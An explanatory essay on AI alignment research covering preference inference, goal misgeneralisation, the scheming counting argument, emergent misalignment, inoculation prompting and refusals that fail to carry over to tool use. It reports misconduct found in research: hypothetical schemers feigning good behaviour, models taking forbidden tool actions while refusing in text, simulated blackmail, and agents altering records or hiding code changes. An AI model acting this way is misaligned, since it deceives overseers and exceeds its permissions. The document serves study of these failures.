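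In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's general model, Claude. This is strong evidence that a general model can do outstanding work in a highly specialised field. But Claude had specialist help from Alpöge, who guided the approach for much of the way, and from Lean, which checked the result. Goldfeder and colleagues could respond that they recommend combining specialised components. However, the component that found the mathematical argument was not the kind of specialist they meant, but a language model that can also write code and answer questions about history.

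### Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues have another objection to language models that generate one token at a time: "their errors diverge exponentially with prediction length". They cite a 2024 lecture by LeCun, which gives the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the probability of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting 1,000 tokens right is about 0.004%.

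The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If the model instead notices and corrects 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.01%, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without one rises to about 90%. Whether long tasks are feasible therefore depends on how often a model makes errors and how well it can detect and correct them.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games released in March 2026, offers a test. The games have no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. R&D World gives an early best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its private reasoning between moves. In one run at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels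 it completed.

Some games run for hundreds of steps, and ARC Prize quotes from notes that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. If each of those 708 steps took 1,000 tokens of reasoning, an average of one fatal error per million tokens would cut the chance of success to about one half. A model that could not recover from mistakes would therefore be unlikely to score near 100%. In these games, the player sees the result of each action and can change its plan.

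Memory made a large difference. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% when the setup preserved its reasoning but 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty to a setup that discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. Some failures on long tasks that look like accumulated errors may therefore come from lost information.

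The games also bear on LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact code and used them to plan several moves ahead. When it could run programs, it wrote simulations of the games and, in one game, a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that such a model can learn to predict the consequences of its actions in a simple world. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, unlike the real world. The results don't resolve LeCun's main concern about how machines will learn to act in physical surroundings.

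The Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, shows how much longer a task can be when each step is checked. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 24 million. Lean avoids this problem by rejecting any step that doesn't follow, so the model can try again. LeCun's formula is more realistic for tasks where mistakes go unnoticed until the end, such as a long calculation that a model does without checking its work.

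## Inferring human preferences from behaviour

On the discussion forum LessWrong, a user called .CLI asked whether the no free lunch theorems imply that no single technique could always align an advanced AI system. The user's first thought was "probably not", because the theorems cover all possible problems and alignment problems are only a subset.

This is correct because one method can still be the best on every problem in the subset. For instance, always answering yes to a yes-or-no question is right half the time when both answers are equally common, but it is right every time when the answer is always yes.

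Even when the set of problems is small, no method that relies only on the data can solve two problems that provide the same data but need different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this happens when an AI system tries to learn what people want by watching what they do.

### Rewards and planners

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward that its developers specify, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, and a system can then pursue that reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used this method to estimate travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which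 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

The method needs an assumption about how people turn wants into acts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The reward R gives a number to each action in each situation. The policy π lists what the person does in each situation. The planner p turns the reward into the policy:

p(R) = π

A person's skills, mistakes and biases are all part of the planner p. An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward function R.

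Suppose someone at a vending machine can take an apple or crisps, and always takes the crisps. Suppose also that they definitely want one of the two more. A planner has to specify what they would do in either case, so there are four planners:

| Planner | Takes, if they want the apple | Takes, if they want the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Apple | Crisps |
| Perverse | Crisps | Apple |
| Always the apple | Apple | Apple |
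| Always the crisps | Crisps | Crisps |

Four of the eight combinations produce the observed behaviour. Someone who wants the crisps could be rational or could take crisps out of habit. Someone who wants the apple could have the same habit or could always do the opposite of what they want. Each preference appears in two of the four combinations, so the behaviour gives no reason to favour either.

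Watching more choices doesn't help. With ten choices of this kind, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of wants and 1,024 possible policies. Every pattern of wants fits the observed policy under exactly 1,024¹⁰²³ planners, by the same counting as in the no free lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

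An AI system that acts on such evidence can do badly. Suppose it scores 1 for handing over the snack the person wants and 0 otherwise. If it always hands over crisps, it loses 1 whenever the person wanted the apple. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses 1/2 on average whichever snack the person wanted, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function for which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

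### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows, as its second result, that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the possibility that people always do the opposite of what they want, even though such a preference often helps learners get around no free lunch theorems. In NIPS's reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer considered this the main new contribution, since the first result closely followed Everitt and colleagues.

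Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by their Kolmogorov complexity. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

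In the first pair, the person at the vending machine wants nothing and acts from habit. In the second, they just want to do whatever they actually do.

To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour takes a million bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra instructions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be more than 200 bits simpler than a degenerate one.

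Reversing the reward is just as easy. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the reversed pair fits the same behaviour. The reversal takes only a few instructions. A person with ordinary wants and a perverse person with the opposite wants therefore have almost the same complexity.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. Counting running time as well doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still allows a degenerate pair that puts the policy into the planner for half of all situations and into the reward for the other half.

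### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra instructions are short. As with Solomonoff induction, someone could invent a language that gives the correct pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The NIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version did not limit the length of the extra instructions. If they were long, a vast number of pairs would count as "simple" and the result would mean little. But this objection seems minor, because operations such as reversing a sign are short in any ordinary language.

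A more serious gap is that pairs of similar complexity can still have very different prior weights. If the correct pair were the shortest and every degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, Solomonoff's prior would give the correct pair about a million times the weight of any single degenerate pair. The proof allows this. To rule it out, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, which they state as a conjecture, that any pair people would find sensible is much more complex than the simplest pair.

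Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons for this claim. One is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that a sensible pair is complex, but the behaviour is complex too, and every pair that fits it must reproduce the same effects. They also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is weak evidence, because simple laws of physics also took a long time to find.

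One argument that behaviour alone doesn't show what people want is that people disagree about what is rational. Judgements differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person after a discussion. If informed people can't agree whether a habit is a mistake or a preference, the behaviour probably doesn't show which it is, and we need extra information to decide. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may also be a model of the brain in which no separate part corresponds to wants.

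Two pairs can predict the same behaviour at the vending machine and still differ in practice, because a machine that serves one reward hands over crisps and one that serves the other hands over an apple. A sceptic might object that the argument proves too much, since any theory in physics can also be replaced with a degenerate one, such as a bare list of everything that happens. But *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, notes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use.

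Simplicity might still favour the right pair, but nobody has shown that it does, and the disagreements about rationality give good reason to doubt it. Determining which acts are mistakes requires further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They observe that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

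### Assuming a planner

The usual way to infer preferences from behaviour is to assume that people are rational apart from random errors. In the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value to the person and β measures how consistently they choose well. If someone is choosing between crisps and an apple, and the crisps are worth 1 more to them, they take the crisps 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

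This excludes the perverse planner, but it still leaves many possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential". Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation, and let γ be the discount factor, which is the value now of one unit of reward a step later. Then replacing R with

R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

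leaves behaviour unchanged. Over a whole plan the added terms cancel, except for −Φ(first situation), which is the same for every plan.

For example, let γ be 0.98 and let Φ be 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Someone who enters the kitchen gains an extra 980, then loses 1,000 on leaving one step later. Discounted to the time of entry, that loss is 980, so the visit is no more or less attractive than before.

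Economists remove this ambiguity by fixing some values in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers set the value of giving up the story to zero and measured all other values against it. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the readers' behaviour.

The ambiguity matters most when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant failed completely with a method that mixes the reward with facts about the original body, but developed a new crawling gait with a reward learned by a method designed to separate the two.

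### When the model of people is slightly wrong

No simple formula describes human choice exactly, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models can fail badly if their discount factor is even slightly wrong. In the kitchen example, if the person's real discount factor is 0.99, the loss of 1,000 is worth 990 at the time of entry, so the terms no longer cancel and each visit has a net value of −10. A learner that assumes 0.98 cannot tell whether the reward contains these terms. If the other rewards are around 1, the terms would make the kitchen look like a place to avoid.

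These are worst-case results. A learner that preferred rewards without huge terms that nearly cancel would avoid this example, but that preference is another assumption. Skalse and Abate also proved that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but they note that their proof covers only people who are almost indifferent between their options.

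Other researchers are more optimistic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions under which a more accurate model of people always gives a more accurate reward, and reports that small errors did little harm in simulations where the conditions probably held. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a slightly different reward would explain the person's behaviour exactly. The learned reward then works in new settings about as well as the person does. Under this approach, a wrong value for β only rescales the reward. If a person takes the crisps 73% of the time, the crisps are worth 1 more than the apple when β is 1 and 0.5 more when β is 2. All other differences halve too, so comparisons between options stay the same.

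A model of human choice can fit the data well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring is noisily rational for some reward. If the person isn't choosing that way, the inferred reward may not match their preferences.

The same problems affect language models trained on people's choices between two answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons instead of keeping it fixed, so that choices probably affected by bias count for less. This method still requires someone to decide which choices those are.

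Combining different people's choices adds another ambiguity. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison between two answers then splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because no rater puts B at the top in the first case, while a third do in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when raters differ, choices between pairs cannot identify the mixture of preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

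### Learning people's errors

A system could learn the person's planner from tasks where their goal is known, instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

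They tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Some of these simulated people were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or too easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. A second method had no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a rational planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

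| Assumption | Average score |
|---|---|
| People are rational | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| No rewards known, planner starts close to rational | 86.4% |
| No rewards known, planner starts untrained | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the network had no basis for choosing among the many pairs. The modest assumption that people are roughly rational was enough to raise the score to 86.4%.

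Using a neural network as the planner lowered performance. For simulated people who were rational, an exact calculation that assumed rationality scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The loss may be smaller with current networks than with the one used in 2019. The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of error across tasks, which is a more lasting limitation, and it needs someone to specify what people wanted in the first 7,000 examples.

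### Speech and inner workings

Asking people what they want does not avoid this problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a degenerate pair can explain it like any other act. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose words we explain without taking them literally.

He hopes that a few labelled examples, such as a statement that a particular effect is a bias, would teach a system enough to interpret psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. He argues that the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste, and that moral ideas of purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A system could then classify the labelled examples correctly and still misclassify others.

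In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone might always take the crisps but approve when a machine offers an apple. If the person's wants are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but we would still need to know whether what people do or what they approve of is closer to what they want.

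Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that he is very unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to lose to flatter him, and infer from his confidence that he has them. Alice is rational in both cases, but her preferences are opposite. Her thought process would show which explanation is correct, but only to someone who knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

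### Concepts learned from human text

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) considers whether a system trained only to predict the world might acquire a usable concept of human values. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything the person does without showing which features of the molecules were the person's values.

Real networks can't track every molecule, so they must summarise. Wentworth notes that many image networks represent "tree" simply, for instance by the activity of a single unit, although nobody designed them to. He thinks this happens because the concept captures what matters about a tree from a distance. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a similarly simple form. Current language models can explain in ordinary words why the student with the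 late paper probably misjudged the time, which is some evidence for this step.

Developers would then have to make the system pursue that concept. They could train it on human feedback and hope that it used its existing concept of values to predict the feedback. But feedback only roughly indicates what people want, and a system might predict it better by modelling how people give it, including their errors. The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal these errors, and Wentworth warned that no such data may exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the concept was there, and the whole approach about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was a system that learned to look as if it was doing what people wanted.

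Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies when a network learns from text, because the normative assumptions come from the people who wrote it. Their writing is full of judgements about who wanted what and who made a mistake, and a network trained to predict it has to learn how they make such judgements. The developers still have to supply the last assumption, that the system should act on these judgements.

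## How alignment training generalises

Developers align a language model mainly by training it on examples of good behaviour and rewarding it for behaving well. But different motives can lead to the same behaviour in training. A model that answers honestly may value honesty, or it may only want high ratings, which honest answers usually earn. Examples in which both motives lead to the same answer cannot distinguish them, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it acquires. Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour involves the same ambiguity, but developers have an advantage over an observer because they choose the training examples.

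### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the network had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

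In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put them in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the inductive bias.

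A few informative examples can change what an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

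### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers a more dangerous motive. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. He estimated about a 25% chance that standard training would produce a schemer if the model was goal-directed, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than a human.

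One argument for expecting schemers is that they outnumber the other possible models that would earn a high reward. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

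In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. Yet the network learned to add. Networks can also learn functions that generalise badly. In another experiment they cite, researchers rewarded networks for failing on new cases and found weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%.

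Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument fails because it treats every possibility as equally likely. They also reject its picture of a goal as a separate part of the model that could be replaced without changing the rest. They argue that keeping the ability to pursue any goal would use a lot of the model's resources, so training is more likely to produce many context-dependent habits, which people then describe as a goal. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

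Several commenters on their essay accept that equal weights are wrong but argue that a weighted count can still favour schemers. Suppose each extra bit in a function's description halves its prior, as in Solomonoff induction. A function unrelated to addition has about a 2^(−14,000) chance of fitting all 992 examples. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, its weight is about 2^13,500 times the combined weight of all the functions that fit by luck. The weighted count therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

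This penalty doesn't apply to schemers, because they don't need to memorise the right answers. They can work out what the developers want and do it. Suppose that specifying any goal takes 20 bits and that scheming takes s extra bits. Each schemer has a prior 2^s times smaller than that of a model that directly pursues the intended goal, but there are about 2²⁰ schemers, so together they are 2^(20−s) times as likely as that model. This makes schemers about a thousand times as likely if s is 10, and about a thousand times less likely if s is 30.

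The argument therefore depends on weights that nobody has measured. One commenter argues that s should be small for a very capable model, since such a model can already plan and deceive. But deception takes more computation, because the model must track both the truth and its story, so a prior that penalises running time would favour honesty. Belrose and Pope add that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could succeed. Experiments on simplicity bias support their premise for small networks and simple functions, but didn't measure how networks acquire goals.

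Another commenter points to CoinRun. When the coin was placed randomly in the levels, the agents learned to seek it, although astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence against weighting all such policies equally. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because those agents could not have planned to deceive anyone.

### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

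In the original CoinRun levels, the wrong goal fitted the training data as well as the right one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that training can lead to a wrong solution even when the right one fits the data better. They use singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

Suppose one group of weight settings gives a simple but misaligned solution and another gives a complex, aligned one. After n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms,

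ln(odds in favour of the simple solution) = a ln n − b n

Here b is how much lower the aligned solution's average loss is, and a is how much more complex it is, as measured by the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is lower when many nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

With a = 50 and b = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 361 after 10,000 examples, so the learner overwhelmingly favours the simple solution. After 100,000 examples it is about −424, so the learner favours the aligned solution. The preference switches at about 54,500 examples, or at about 671,000 if b is 0.001.

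An important rule that rarely comes up adds little to b, because b is an average over all the training examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values contain many such exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a rough heuristic that fits most of the data could be much simpler than the intended behaviour.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but ordinary training may behave differently. The researchers cite an experiment in which transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, as the theory suggests. But in that case the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised the data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hinder alignment, depending on which solution is simpler.

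### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

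The original experiment had two controls. One model trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the second control used the same code as the main experiment, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference was whether the code implied bad intentions.

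Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can do well on the standard questions and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. But when the prompt required answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. GPT-4.1 trained on the "legitimate purpose" data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing, while the rate for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero.

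In another test, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misalignment had spread beyond recipes but still depended on a connection to fish.

Later training on good behaviour reduces misalignment but does not fully remove it. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the coding format, about ten times its rate on the standard questions.

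### Why the broad solution comes more easily

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why this narrow solution is harder to learn. In 2025 they produced emergent misalignment with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed the effect across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changed the model only very slightly.

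A follow-up by Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow, task-specific misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) attributes this to the broad solution being more stable, having a lower loss and having more influence on how the model predicts its pre-training text. We can think of the narrow solution as the broad one plus a condition, such as "only when the subject is medicine". If every training example is about medicine, learning the condition brings no benefit.

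In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but remained better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong cases. This supports the idea that training favours the broadly misaligned solution, though other methods might still find a narrow one.

Pre-training may make the broad solution easier by giving the model a concept of a bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature inside GPT-4o that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing the feature's activity pushed the model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Increasing a single feature caused an aligned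 model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different but compatible explanation: narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier alignment training. Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

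Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model simply turns into an evil character. They found that misalignment generalised unevenly across 822 questions. The closer a question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and an "evilness" score.

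Rewriting datasets without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Changing insecure code into an advice format also reduced it. The changes inside the models also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

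*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial details matter too. A few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because their responses differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were equalised, further training could make the models misaligned again. Given this result and the work of Li and colleagues, it is hard to predict the effect of fine-tuning from the subject of the data alone.

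### Changing the stated context

If a model learns from what an example implies, developers can change what it learns by changing the example's context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction after training.

In a simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept answering in Spanish but stopped using capitals.

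The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The last also causes some emergent misalignment, although its answers are harmless. On all three datasets, the models still learned the narrow behaviour but were much less misaligned in general than without the line.

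Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so the model has less reason to change its behaviour in general. Suppose the probability that a model gives a particular insecure answer is normally 1%, but 80% after the instruction. Its log loss on that answer is 6.6 bits without the instruction and 0.3 bits with it, so training has much less loss to reduce.

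Two experiments support this explanation by showing that what a model already believes affects what it learns next. In one, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded one that omitted the errors did not. In the other, researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on such associations worked only after the model had learned them.

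After inoculation, a model can still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembles the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as the 90 examples. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never gave that name without the instruction. But they gave it nearly 100% of the time with the instruction, and the rate was often substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only when the wording was very similar to that prompt.

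### From conversation to tool use

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation. The model might learn to avoid helping with harm, or just to write a refusal. In the second case, it might still help with harm when it can also send money or change records.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found that all of them sometimes attempted forbidden actions while refusing in text. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

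Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in conversation fails to carry over. They wrote matching requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without access to tools. A request might involve changing a student's grade or retrieving a patient's record, and fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in conversation:

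| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe tool call | Unsafe tool call, with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate is less reassuring than it looks. The requests with tools named the tools explicitly, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Even so, these rates are too high to treat refusals in conversation as evidence of safe actions.

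Training on conversations can improve a model's behaviour in a very different setting. In simulated tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this evaluation. In one of the training sets, which did not closely resemble the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight. Anthropic also trained models on stories and other documents, including discussions of Claude's values.

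This is encouraging, but the models may have scored perfectly partly because they recognised the test. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other simulations in which agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, raised the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which narrow training in good behaviour spreads in the same way. Anthropic's results fit that idea, although its training was broader than a single narrow task.

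### The same recipe in different models

There is some good evidence that one training method can work in many settings. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that fine-tuning and human feedback are surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. Tan and colleagues found that a single instruction worked on three quite different datasets, and they repeated the result with a smaller GPT model and a Qwen model.

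The same fine-tuning can affect models very differently. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven open models on 80 written refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary answers, none of which contained tool calls. They then measured how often the models would use a tool to fetch a web page for a harmful purpose. This rate fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four models, two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one used it less often for them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

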